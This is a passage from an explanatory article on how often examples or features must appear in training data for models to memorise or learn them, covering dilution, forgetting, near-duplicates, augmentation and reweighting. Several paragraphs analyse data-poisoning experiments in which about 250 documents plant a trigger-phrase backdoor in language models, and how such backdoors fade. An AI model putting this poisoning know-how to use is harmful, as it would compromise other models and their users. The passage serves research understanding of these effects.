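The *Hubble* paper concludes that a text's frequency relative to the size of the collection determines memorisation. Its comparison shows that the count alone does not determine memorisation, but not that the share alone does. That would require text planted 16 times in the smaller collection to be memorised as much as text planted 80 times in the larger one, which is the same share, and no text was planted 80 times.

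Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that share had an even stronger effect. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, the models recalled almost nothing. Recall began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, recall stayed near zero up to a 30% share, then reached 80% at a 40% share.

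These percentages describe the whole collection of biographies, so each person can still be rare. At a share of 20%, each of the 320,000 people accounts for less than a millionth of the training text.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the small model needed longer training by extending the run at 20% to 512 billion tokens. Recall was still near zero after the model had processed each biography about 3,000 times. A high count is therefore not always enough, even though other small models in the experiments described earlier learned invented facts from dozens or hundreds of exposures.

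### When the model grows with the data

Souly and colleagues' main experiment increased dataset size and model size together, while the *Hubble* comparison kept model size fixed. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) varied dataset size and model size separately. They planted multiple-choice questions in the training text and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar questions it hadn't been trained on.

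When they kept the model at 124 million parameters and added data, the effect disappeared. Twelve copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the model trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of text, but made no significant difference at 15 times that amount. When model and data grew together, the effect of a fixed number of copies did not shrink:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy, unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
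|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

The share of the data made up by four copies of a question falls 13-fold from the first row of the table to the last, yet the gain from those copies rises from 6 points to 16. Twelve copies in 2.5 billion tokens is about the same share as 144 copies in 32 billion, but accuracy is 57% with 12 copies and 95% with 144.

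Larger models learn more from each copy, which offsets the dilution. On the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. The larger *Hubble* models also memorised texts with fewer copies.

Gu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how well the two effects cancel. In a separate experiment, they estimated how frequent a biography has to be before a model with $M$ parameters recalls it, and found that this frequency falls as $M^{-1.152}$. The required count is the frequency times the number of training tokens. If the tokens grow in proportion to $M$, then

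$$\text{required count} \propto M^{-1.152}\times M = M^{-0.152}$$

Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would reduce the required count by a little over a third. Souly and colleagues tested 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could easily have missed a change of that size. The same rule therefore gives a threshold share for a fixed model and a nearly constant count for models that grow with their data. However, this extrapolates a long way, from small models and invented biographies to backdoors in much larger models.

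Souly and colleagues also saw no dilution when they varied the amount of data fourfold at a fixed model size, a result that still doesn't fit. The length of training may explain it. Their longest runs used twice the compute-optimal amount of text, while the *Hubble* comparison used up to 3.7 times that amount and Bordt and colleagues used up to 15 times.

### Forgetting between exposures

Dilution takes time because it works largely through forgetting between exposures. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by inserting invented passages into the ongoing training of OLMo, an open language model, ten times at intervals of 100 steps. The gain per exposure was larger with 7 billion parameters than with 1 billion, but no larger late in training than early on.

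A simple calculation shows how fading can turn a count into a share. Suppose each exposure adds $g$ to the log-probability of a fact, and the gain fades exponentially over a typical time $\tau$. If $k$ exposures are spread evenly over a training run of length $T$, the total at the end is about

$$gk\cdot\frac{\tau}{T}\left(1-e^{-T/\tau}\right)$$

When the training length $T$ is much shorter than $\tau$, the total is close to $gk$, so only the count matters. When $T$ is much longer than $\tau$, the total is close to $gk\tau/T$, which is proportional to the share. Making the run five times longer without adding occurrences lowers the total by 9% if $T$ goes from $0.05\tau$ to $0.25\tau$, by 69% if it goes from $\tau$ to $5\tau$, and by 80% if it goes from $10\tau$ to $50\tau$.

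The forgetting time also seems to grow with the model. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions four times each into the training of two OLMo models. Accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter model rose by an average of 17 points, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 25,000 steps. The smaller model has 5.9 times fewer parameters, and stretching its forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9 made it match the larger model's. If $\tau$ is proportional to model size, then training each model on a fixed number of tokens per parameter keeps $T/\tau$ constant, and the effect again depends on the number of occurrences rather than their share of the data.

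The exponential is a simplification, because Chang and colleagues found that forgetting follows a power law and slows over time. Two models are also limited evidence for a scaling rule.

Weight decay causes part of the forgetting, because it shrinks earlier weight changes a little at every step. Bordt and colleagues calculated that the direct contribution of the first 40% of training has decayed to nothing by the end in OLMo 7B, as has that of the first 10% in Llama 3 405B. Forgetting in their experiments was faster than weight decay alone would produce.

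Timing can therefore matter as much as the count. In *Hubble*, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on all the copies in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. A model trained on them all in the last quarter memorised more than one trained on copies spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues instead found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were evenly spread, but their copies were in random order, so the timing differed much less between questions.

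It is uncertain how completely models forget repeated examples. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, clean training on five times the compute-optimal amount of text erased the effect of even 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test and still found a significant effect of 144 copies after the same amount of clean training. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that forgetting levels off before memorization reaches zero, and that larger models retain more. Complete forgetting may depend on new data. When Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, their model also stopped forgetting before the effect reached zero.

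### Limited capacity and distinctive triggers

Gu and colleagues explain their threshold by capacity instead. A model can store only so much information, and training spends that capacity wherever it lowers the average loss most. Let $r$ be the share of biographies in the text, $p$ the frequency of one fact within the biographies, and $F(M)$ the best possible loss on web text with capacity $M$. One more unit of capacity lowers the average loss by $rp$ if it stores facts, and by $(1-r)\,|F'(M)|$ if it stores patterns of web text. An ideal learner therefore starts storing facts only when

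$$rp > (1-r)\,|F'(M)|$$

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns of web text, so $|F'(M)|$ is smaller and rarer facts become worth storing. The condition does not depend on the length of training, which would explain why 3,000 exposures had no effect.

The forgetting explanation also predicts that longer training at a fixed share won't help, since each fact settles at a level where gains and losses balance. But it predicts a gradual response to the share, and Gu and colleagues found a sharp one, even in the validation loss. They also found a sharp change when they tried to get around the threshold. At a low share of biography text, they kept only some of the 1.28 million people, so that each one appeared more often. Recall rose to 24% when they kept a quarter of the people and 40% when they kept 56%, then dropped back to near zero when they kept 62.5%.

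A backdoor may need few occurrences because it takes up little of the model's capacity. The model learns the same rule from all 250 documents, and that rule changes its predictions over a whole passage, whereas learning someone's birth city changes its predictions for only a token or two. Unlike the rare verb forms described earlier, the trigger phrase also has no competitors in the clean text.

The backdoors were distinctive, but models still forgot them. In the language-switching experiment, their success declined slowly as training continued on clean text, and in Llama 3.1 8B enough clean fine-tuning reduced it to almost zero. Bordt and colleagues warn that unique strings may fade differently from benchmark questions. None of these experiments tested this by planting a trigger and an ordinary fact in the same run.

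### What counts as a repetition?

All of these comparisons depend on a reliable count, but ordinary text is full of passages that are almost the same. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured the effect of these near-copies. They trained existing models further on a 100-token passage together with altered versions of it, and tested how reliably an outsider could tell that the passage had been in the training data. Then they calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

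| Change to the copy | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Order of 10% of token pairs reversed | about 0.53 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. With 10% of the tokens replaced, choosing substitutes that fit the context raised the value of a copy only from 0.54 to 0.65. In Imperial College's own summary, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) says that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. This overstates the result for paraphrases.

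Shilov and colleagues then searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each passage also had 4,000 near-copies within 14 token edits, and more than 20,000 within 50. The experiments suggest that each of the 4,000 has at least 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy. If these effects add up, the passage has an effective count of at least 3,400 instead of 1,000. These passages are unusually repetitive, so the correction would be smaller for most text.

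Developers often go further and delete any stretch of 50 tokens that appears word for word elsewhere. The researchers estimate that this would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each passage.

Paraphrases have a much larger effect when a model is learning facts. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, exact copies raised the probability of a fact faster than paraphrases did, but the gain also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two had similar effects. In *Hubble*, when the counts were high, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than one trained on exact copies. But models trained on rewritten versions of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still failed to answer the originals.

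Even identical copies can act like different ones if the training task changes. In fill-in-the-middle training, the program cuts each text into a beginning, middle and end, and the model fills in the middle. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared this method with ordinary left-to-right training on repeated book excerpts. Because the cuts fell in different places each time, the fill-in-the-middle model memorised the excerpts more slowly at first, but after many repetitions it could reproduce more short passages than the left-to-right model.

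## Does data augmentation make a model learn rare features?

Near-copies often get into a training set by accident, but developers also make them on purpose, which is called data augmentation. They usually mirror, shift or crop images, or reword text. This can help a model learn a rare feature in two ways.

Data augmentation can help a model learn a rare feature in two ways. The first is to make the feature more common. Suppose a developer mirrors all 20,000 photographs in the cow example and adds the mirror images to the training set. The 9,990 right-facing cows produce 9,990 new left-facing ones, so the share of pictures with left-facing cows rises from 0.05% to 25% (10,000 of 40,000). The second is to make competing features harder to use. Shen and colleagues give the example of blurring black-and-white photographs, which weakens the fine texture of grass, so the network relies more on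 the cow.

### Balancing the features

In a theoretical model where every example contains one of $K$ features and a private noise vector, Shen and colleagues prove that raising the frequency of rare features can be enough for a network to learn them. Their augmentation uses $K-1$ transformations. The first turns each feature into the next and the last feature into feature 1, the second moves every feature two places along, and so on. Adding the transformed copies to the $n$ original examples gives $nK$ examples. Each feature occurs in exactly $n$ of them, a share of $1/K$, however rare it was before. The transformations also scramble the noise, so the network would have to memorise each altered copy separately.

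Without augmentation, the network memorises the noise before it learns feature $k$ if $\rho_k \ll \sigma^q/n$. In the enlarged set, it learns every feature first if

$$\frac{1}{K} \gg \frac{\sigma^q}{nK}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \sigma^q \ll n$$

The number of features cancels out, so the only requirement is that the original dataset has many more examples than the cutoff $\sigma^q$. The table continues the earlier example, with $\sigma = 4$, $q = 3$ and a cutoff of 64 occurrences, but assumes the data contain just two features. Learning times again omit common factors.

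| | Original data | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Occurrences of the common feature | 19,990 | 20,000 |
| Occurrences of the rare feature | 10 | 20,000 |
| Time to learn the common feature | 1 | 2 |
| Time to learn the rare feature | 2,000 | 2 |
| Time to memorise the noise | 312 | 625 |

Most of the gain comes from the rare feature occurring more often. Even if the transformation left the noise unchanged, each noise vector would occur only twice, and the network would memorise it at time 312, long after learning both features. The new occurrences come from the 19,990 common examples, each with its own noise, whereas unaltered copies of the ten rare examples would repeat the same ten noise vectors.

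According to the theorem, a network trained on the augmented set makes almost no errors on new examples by the time it classifies the whole set correctly with a clear margin. In the paper's sample setting, a network trained without augmentation would get roughly a quarter of new examples wrong.

A convolutional network may still need this help when the rare and common versions differ only in position, even though it applies the same filters everywhere. Shen and colleagues tested this with artificial inputs of 15 pixels, one of which indicated the label while the rest contained noise. In a balanced training set, the informative pixel was in each position about equally often. A larger set added correctly labeled examples with the informative pixel always in the same place. Unless the noise was very strong, the extra examples did not help a network with two convolutional layers learn the other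 positions. It did no better on balanced test data than it had with the balanced training set, and sometimes did worse.

The theory doesn't predict harm from extra common examples, because its cutoff is a fixed count. Weight decay may explain the drop. When training averages the loss over a larger dataset, the examples of a rare version make up less of that average, while the penalty on the weights stays the same.

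Developers rarely have a transformation that turns a common feature into a rare one. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* that flipping or rotating a picture cannot turn a brown cow into a black one, or a front view into a side view. The developer has to know which feature is rare and how to produce it without changing the correct label. Mirroring a handwritten "b", for example, changes the correct label to "d".

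### Cutting and mixing images

Some augmentations don't require the developer to know what the rare feature is. Cutout blanks out a random part of an image. CutMix fills that part with a piece of another image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Mixup takes a weighted average of two whole images and of their labels.

Oh and Yun analysed the first two in a model where each example has a feature, one patch of strong noise and several patches of weaker noise. Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise but leaves the feature. The network can't use the strong noise to fit that copy, so the copy still produces a gradient for the feature. The feature then competes with the weaker noise instead, which lowers the cutoff.

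In the simulation, plain training learned only the most common feature. Cutout also learned the feature that appeared in 15% of the examples (about 22), but not the one that appeared in 5%. The squared length of the weaker noise was about 45, well above 22, so noise strength is again only a rough guide to the cutoff for learning a feature. A larger cut removes more noise, but it also removes the feature more often.

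A network trained with CutMix learned all three features almost equally well. If CutMix combines three patches from a picture of a cow with five from a picture without one, it labels the result three-eighths cow. A network can come close to matching such labels by giving every patch about the same influence. Oh and Yun prove that, at the lowest possible loss, all patches of a training example contribute equally, regardless of how rare or strong they are. This includes patches of pure noise, so the network also memorises noise, which they warn could reduce accuracy on real images.

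Zou and colleagues prove a similar result for Mixup, showing that it learns rare features that plain training misses. These features occur about $n^{1/4}$ times in $n$ examples, or ten times in 10,000 if constants are ignored. Averaging two images puts a rare and a common feature into the same input, which links their gradients, so fast learning of the common feature also speeds up learning of the rare one. The proof requires extremely high-dimensional data, with patches of far more than $10^{24}$ numbers for 10,000 examples. The analysis also implies that most of the benefit comes early in training. In experiments, networks did as well or better when the researchers switched Mixup off partway through.

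### Weakening a competing feature

Shen and colleagues tested the second way augmentation can help by augmenting only a spurious feature. They added the same row of random pixels to some of the 32-pixel-high cat and dog pictures in CIFAR-10. In one version, the row was at height 9 in cat pictures and height 22 in dog pictures. On each training pass, they moved the row up or down by at most two pixels. The test pictures did not have the row.

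The row stayed in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs, so its position still indicated the label. The shifts nevertheless improved accuracy on the test pictures, probably because they spread the row over five positions. Each position appears in only a fifth of the exposures, so the network is slower to connect it with the label. Randomly cropping the whole picture, which also moves the animal, sometimes raised accuracy further. When the two rows started next to each other, at heights 15 and 16, their shifted positions overlapped, and accuracy with augmentation hardly depended on how many training pictures contained the row.

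### An unwanted mark can benefit too

In these experiments, the researchers knew which feature was spurious and could alter it separately. Ordinary augmentation alters the whole image and can strengthen unwanted features. When Hartley and Tsaftaris put a letter A on a single CIFAR-10 image, a small convolutional network had an average memorisation score of 0.018. Random crops, contrast changes and horizontal flips raised the average to 0.13. The crops were slight, to avoid cutting off the letter. On MNIST, augmentation raised the average for a fully connected network from 0.0013 to 0.0033. On Fashion-MNIST, the average fell from 0.0093 to 0.0065, but this change was not statistically significant.

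Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that the network trains on a different version of the marked image in every pass, which has much the same effect as putting the letter on several images. The theory of Shen and colleagues shows how this could work. Suppose augmentation makes $m$ altered copies of every example, keeping the feature and scrambling the noise. A feature with $k$ occurrences keeps its share of $k/n$, but the share of each noise vector falls from $1/n$ to $1/(nm)$. The network learns the feature first if

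$$km > \sigma^q$$

To exceed a cutoff of 64, ten images of left-facing cows would need seven copies each, and a letter that appears on a single image would need 65. A program that alters every image differently in each pass would produce those 65 copies in 65 passes. The calculation is the same whether or not the feature is useful. Any feature that remains intact after the alterations, such as the outline of a cow or a patient's name on a scan, gains an advantage over the details they scramble.

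It is hard to say how much of the increase from 0.018 to 0.13 comes from this mechanism. The averages include only images with a score above zero, so they don't show how often a network learned the letter. Other techniques raised the CIFAR-10 score more without creating new versions of the image. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, raised it to 0.38, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, raised it to 1.7. Augmentation may also have prolonged training, which stopped only after ten passes without progress on held-out images.

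### Rewriting text

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that paraphrasing biographies raised recall of the facts in them from 9.7% to 96.6%, as Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. Adding questions and answers about some facts to the pretraining text also improved recall of other facts, but adding them during fine-tuning did not. Allen-Zhu and Li connect these results with whether the model stores a fact in its representation of the person's name or spreads it over the other words of the text. They recommend using small models to rewrite pretraining data.

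Paraphrases did not always help in later experiments. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, exact copies raised the probability of a fact faster than paraphrases did. Lee and colleagues think batch size explains the disagreement, because Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 and Chang and colleagues used 2,048. They tested this with six documents. In small batches, exact repeats helped for about 20 exposures, then performance dropped sharply. With nine paraphrases added to the rotation, models with at least 7 billion parameters kept improving for about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, the two methods gave similar results on questions that required inference, probably because the extra general text in each batch also prevents overfitting. Paraphrasing slightly harmed the model with 1 billion parameters.

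The main experiment used 36 recent papers, court opinions and medical case reports. A language model paraphrased each document and also rewrote it as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. All methods used the same number of tokens about the documents, so each rewrite replaced some repetition of the original. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model after 100 steps with a batch size of 1,024.

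| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Inferences from the document |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Exact repeats | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new formats | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New formats only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The new formats worked better than exact repeats here, but paraphrases did not. The new formats improved results on stated facts even though the rewrites contained the exact answers less often than the originals did. Exact repeats were still better for learning the wording. When completing a sentence from the document, the model gave the missing words about seven times as much probability after training on exact repeats as after training on the new formats alone.

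In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between stating a fact and using it. They taught models invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. Under lenient marking, an answer passed if it contained the fact; under strict marking, it had to reach the right conclusion, for instance that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

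After training on one statement in two formats, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. With 24 varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending the repeated training to 192 steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required applying the fact. The varied examples included some consequences of the fact, which might have given the models an unfair advantage. But 24 varied prompts that required only recall or a paraphrase also cut the gap, from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

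Training on varied examples also made models forget less of what they had learned before. After learning twenty facts one at a time, models trained on varied examples correctly answered 46% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 1% for models trained on repeated statements. A further experiment showed that retention depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, with no clear effect from how they had taught the earlier ones.

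### Repeated or varied queries

In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with variety, using millions of web pages. They trained language models to work as a search index. Given a query such as "nyt connections", the model outputs a two-token code for the page the user wants. In one experiment, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 32 million pages, with two queries per page.

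Increasing the exposures per query from 2 to 16 raised accuracy on the training queries from 20.5% to 67.4%, but lowered accuracy on new queries for the same pages from 17.9% to 14.5%. The model had scored 13.7% before it trained on any of these pages, so the added repetition removed most of its gain on new queries. A 14-billion-parameter model with only two exposures per query scored 64.3% on the training queries, slightly below the model with 16 exposures, but reached 22.1% on the new ones.

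Xu and colleagues then kept the number of exposures fixed, using the 3.8 million pages that had at least 16 training queries. Each page received either two queries eight times each or 16 different queries once each. Accuracy on new queries was 18.6% with two repeated queries and 30.6% with 16 different ones. The advantage of using different queries was 13.5 points for new queries that resembled one of the 16 and 7.3 points for those that resembled none. Each result comes from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

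The varied queries in this experiment came from real searches. The result is strong evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show that 16 machine-written versions of two queries would help as much.

### What the originals lack

To compare altered copies with new examples, Shen and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, some of them originals and the rest altered copies that stayed the same throughout training. With 25,000 originals and one altered copy of each, accuracy was nearly as high as with 50,000 originals. A network is unlikely to learn from one shifted copy per image that position doesn't matter in general, so they conclude that moving a cat's ear by two pixels is almost as useful as adding a new ear to the training data.

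That result is for all ten classes together, each with thousands of originals. A rare feature has few originals, and they may have other things in common. Suppose pictures can contain any of 1,000 background details, each of which appears independently in a tenth of them. If the training set has only three left-facing cows, on average one of these details will be in all three pictures. With ten left-facing cows, almost certainly none will be in all ten. A thousand cropped or recoloured copies of the three pictures would normally all show the same detail, so the network would still have no evidence that the cow's shape matters and the detail doesn't. Mirroring avoids this problem because it produces left-facing cows from thousands of pictures of right-facing cows.

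A language model that rewrites text can also add variation that the originals lack, because it has learned from other text how people write textbooks and blog posts. It doesn't need to be an expert on the subject. Lee and colleagues tried eleven combinations of models and settings for writing the new formats. Accuracy on stated facts ranged from 38.5% to 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases alone. It had no clear relation to how much the rewriting model knew about the documents.

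The rewrites must still include the kind of variation the model will need. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested models on 300 facts that appeared in training only as statements. When a request took the form of a list, the models never gave the right answer. The study then rewrote 5% of the training facts, none of them among the 300. Paraphrasing these facts as other statements raised accuracy on list requests to only 0.3%, but writing them as requests raised it to 38%, and to 74% when 20% of the facts were written that way. The models had learned the form of the request from other facts, much as a network can learn left-facing cows from mirrored right-facing ones.

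Rare items often lack the varied training examples that would help most. In Xu and colleagues' data, the original pages had a median of 98 training queries, while the less visited pages they added later had a median of two. Their main search model, with 4 billion parameters, ranked the correct page first for 78.0% of searches for the original pages and 26.9% of searches for the added ones. The model learned about a tenth as much from extra training examples that contained only a page's address as it did from two real queries. Examples built from page titles and contents might supply some of the missing variety, but Xu and colleagues have not tested them.

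## Do reweighting and oversampling make a model use rare features?

Oversampling and reweighting add no new variation to the training data and only change how much the existing examples count. Oversampling adds unaltered copies of chosen examples. Reweighting multiplies their loss by a factor, the importance weight, which the developer sets by hand and which has nothing to do with the weights inside the network. If example *i* has importance weight $c_i$, the loss becomes

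$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -c_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose the ten left-facing cows have an importance weight of 10 and the other 19,990 pictures have a weight of 1. Each left-facing cow then adds as much to the sum as ten copies of it would, so the two methods give the same gradient on average. (The copies also raise the number of pictures to 20,090, which makes the average step 0.4% smaller.)

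Individual steps differ, though. With importance weights and batches of 128, about one batch in 16 contains a left-facing cow, and that picture counts ten times. With copies, nearly half of the batches contain at least one, and each counts once. Now take training on one picture at a time, and let $g$ be the gradient of a left-facing cow on a network weight that no other picture affects. The average squared gradient on that weight is

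$$\frac{10}{20{,}000}\,(10g)^2 = 0.05\,g^2 \;\text{ with importance weights,}\qquad \frac{100}{20{,}090}\,g^2 \approx 0.005\,g^2 \;\text{ with copies}$$

The variance of the steps is therefore about ten times as large with importance weights as with copies. Adam rescales steps automatically, so here it would cancel almost all of the effect of the importance weight but only part of the effect of the copies.

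### Why importance weights can lose their effect

A network that can classify its whole training set correctly doesn't have to trade one example off against another, and in the long run importance weights may then make no difference. Two examples are enough to show this. A classifier computes the score $wx+b$ from a single input $x$ and answers "rare class" if the score is positive. The example of the rare class is at $x=1$ and has importance weight $c$, and the example of the other class is at $x=-1$. Let $u=w+b$ and $v=w-b$ be the scores in favour of the right answer on each. With the loss $c\,e^{-u}+e^{-v}$, which behaves like cross-entropy once the answers are confident, gradient descent in continuous time gives

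$$u=\ln(1+2ct),\qquad v=\ln(1+2t),\qquad \text{boundary at } x=-\frac{u-v}{u+v}$$

Without an importance weight, the boundary stays at 0, halfway between the examples. The table shows where it is with $c=10$.

| Training time | Score on the rare example | Score on the other example | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.0 | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 7.6 | −0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 14.5 | −0.07 |

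Early in training, the importance weight moves the boundary almost halfway towards the other example, so the classifier assigns many more inputs to the rare class. The rare example's lead settles at $\ln 10$, or 2.3, but both scores keep growing, so the lead becomes smaller relative to them. The boundary therefore moves slowly back towards 0, the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

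Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that if a linear boundary separates the classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary whatever the positive importance weights are. The distance to that boundary shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of gradient steps, and the weights only affect how fast this happens. If no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights change part of the final solution. Pretraining a language model is closer to the non-separable case, because the same opening words can have many continuations, so no model can bring the loss to zero.

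Weight decay also preserves some of the effect of importance weighting, because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w^2+b^2)$ to the two-example problem makes the boundary settle at −0.28 for $\lambda=0.1$ and at −0.15 for $\lambda=0.001$. The importance weight is 10 in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from that number alone how far the boundary will move.

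Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found much the same in real networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each, with 17 settings that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the setting strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes there was no clear connection. The settings even agreed on individual pictures. When the nine networks of each setting voted, 82% of the settings gave the same label to an average test picture, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random seed. (Voting probably raised the first figure a little.)

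Weight decay restored some of the effect of importance weights, but dropout, which does not penalise large weights, restored none. Batch normalisation also helped, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not explain. Early stopping works because the effect takes a long time to fade. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but with the more extreme importance weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle, so the weights still matter in ordinary fine-tuning.

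After Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training pictures from one class, the networks labelled more test pictures as the other class. Importance weights chosen to offset the imbalance did not correct this.

### Logit adjustment

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, correct for rare classes by shifting the logits. The reasoning, which *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) sets out, uses Bayes' rule. The probability of class $y$ given a picture is proportional to the class's share $\pi_y$ multiplied by how well the picture fits the class. A trained network's logit $f_y(x)$ therefore includes $\log \pi_y$, and subtracting this term removes the advantage of common classes:

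$$\text{answer} = \text{the class with the largest } f_y(x) - \tau\log\pi_y$$

Setting $\tau=1$ applies the full correction. A developer can also add $\tau\log\pi_y$ to the logits in the training loss, which makes the network learn larger logits for rare classes.

The correction can be large. In the snake photographs used in *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), the most common species has 6,472 pictures and the rarest has five, so the correction raises the rarest species' log-odds relative to the most common by $\ln(6{,}472/5)$, or about 7.2. As *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out, the calculation assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. But five pictures are unlikely to show everything a species can look like.

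Logit adjustment can lose its effect in the same way as importance weights. In the two-example problem, shifting the rare example's score by a constant $a$ inside the loss gives $e^{-(u-a)}=e^{a}e^{-u}$, which is an importance weight of $e^a$. Multiplying the score has a lasting effect. If the loss on the rare example is $e^{-u/2}$, its score has to grow twice as large as the other example's, and the boundary settles permanently at −1/3. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) reports this difference more generally and finds that multiplying logits leads to larger margins for minority examples.

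Logit adjustment also corrects only for rare labels. In the cow example, half of the pictures show cows, so the adjustment would change nothing for the left-facing cows.

### Private noise or a common competitor

Whether copies and importance weights help depends on what keeps the network from learning the feature. In Shen and colleagues' model, the obstacle is the noise specific to each example. If the $k$ examples with the rare feature get an importance weight of $c$, the network learns the feature at a speed proportional to $ck/n$ and the noise of each of these examples at a speed proportional to $c\sigma^q/n$. Since $c$ multiplies both speeds, the feature must still appear in more than $\sigma^q$ distinct examples. With a cutoff of 64, ten images of left-facing cows are too few, however often the developer copies them.

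When a common spurious feature is the obstacle, changing the proportions of the training data can remove the feature's correlation with the label. In the celebrity photographs (CelebA), 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender helps to predict hair colour. Researchers divide the pictures into four groups, one for each combination of gender and hair colour (blond or not). If all four groups have equal total weight, half of the women and half of the men are blond in the weighted data, and gender no longer helps to predict hair colour. The following methods all use such groups.

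### Adjusting the importance weights during training

Some groups are harder to learn than others, so equal shares don't lead to equal accuracy. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large networks, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

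Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. The training program keeps one importance weight $q_g$ per group. Whenever it processes an example from group $g$, it multiplies $q_g$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the importance weights to add up to one, and multiplies the gradient by $q_g$. A group with a high loss therefore gains influence on training until its loss falls.

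Group DRO fails if the network fits every group perfectly, because the worst training loss is then already close to zero. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA. With weight decay a thousand times stronger than usual, neither method could fit all the training data. Ordinary training fit the other groups at the expense of the smallest and scored 37.8% on the worst group, while group DRO scored 86.7%. Early stopping gave a similar result, with 25.0% for ordinary training and 88.3% for group DRO.

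Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group, which has 56 pictures, and by 1.0 for the largest, which has 3,498. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of pictures in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. The added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

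### Dropping examples from the large groups

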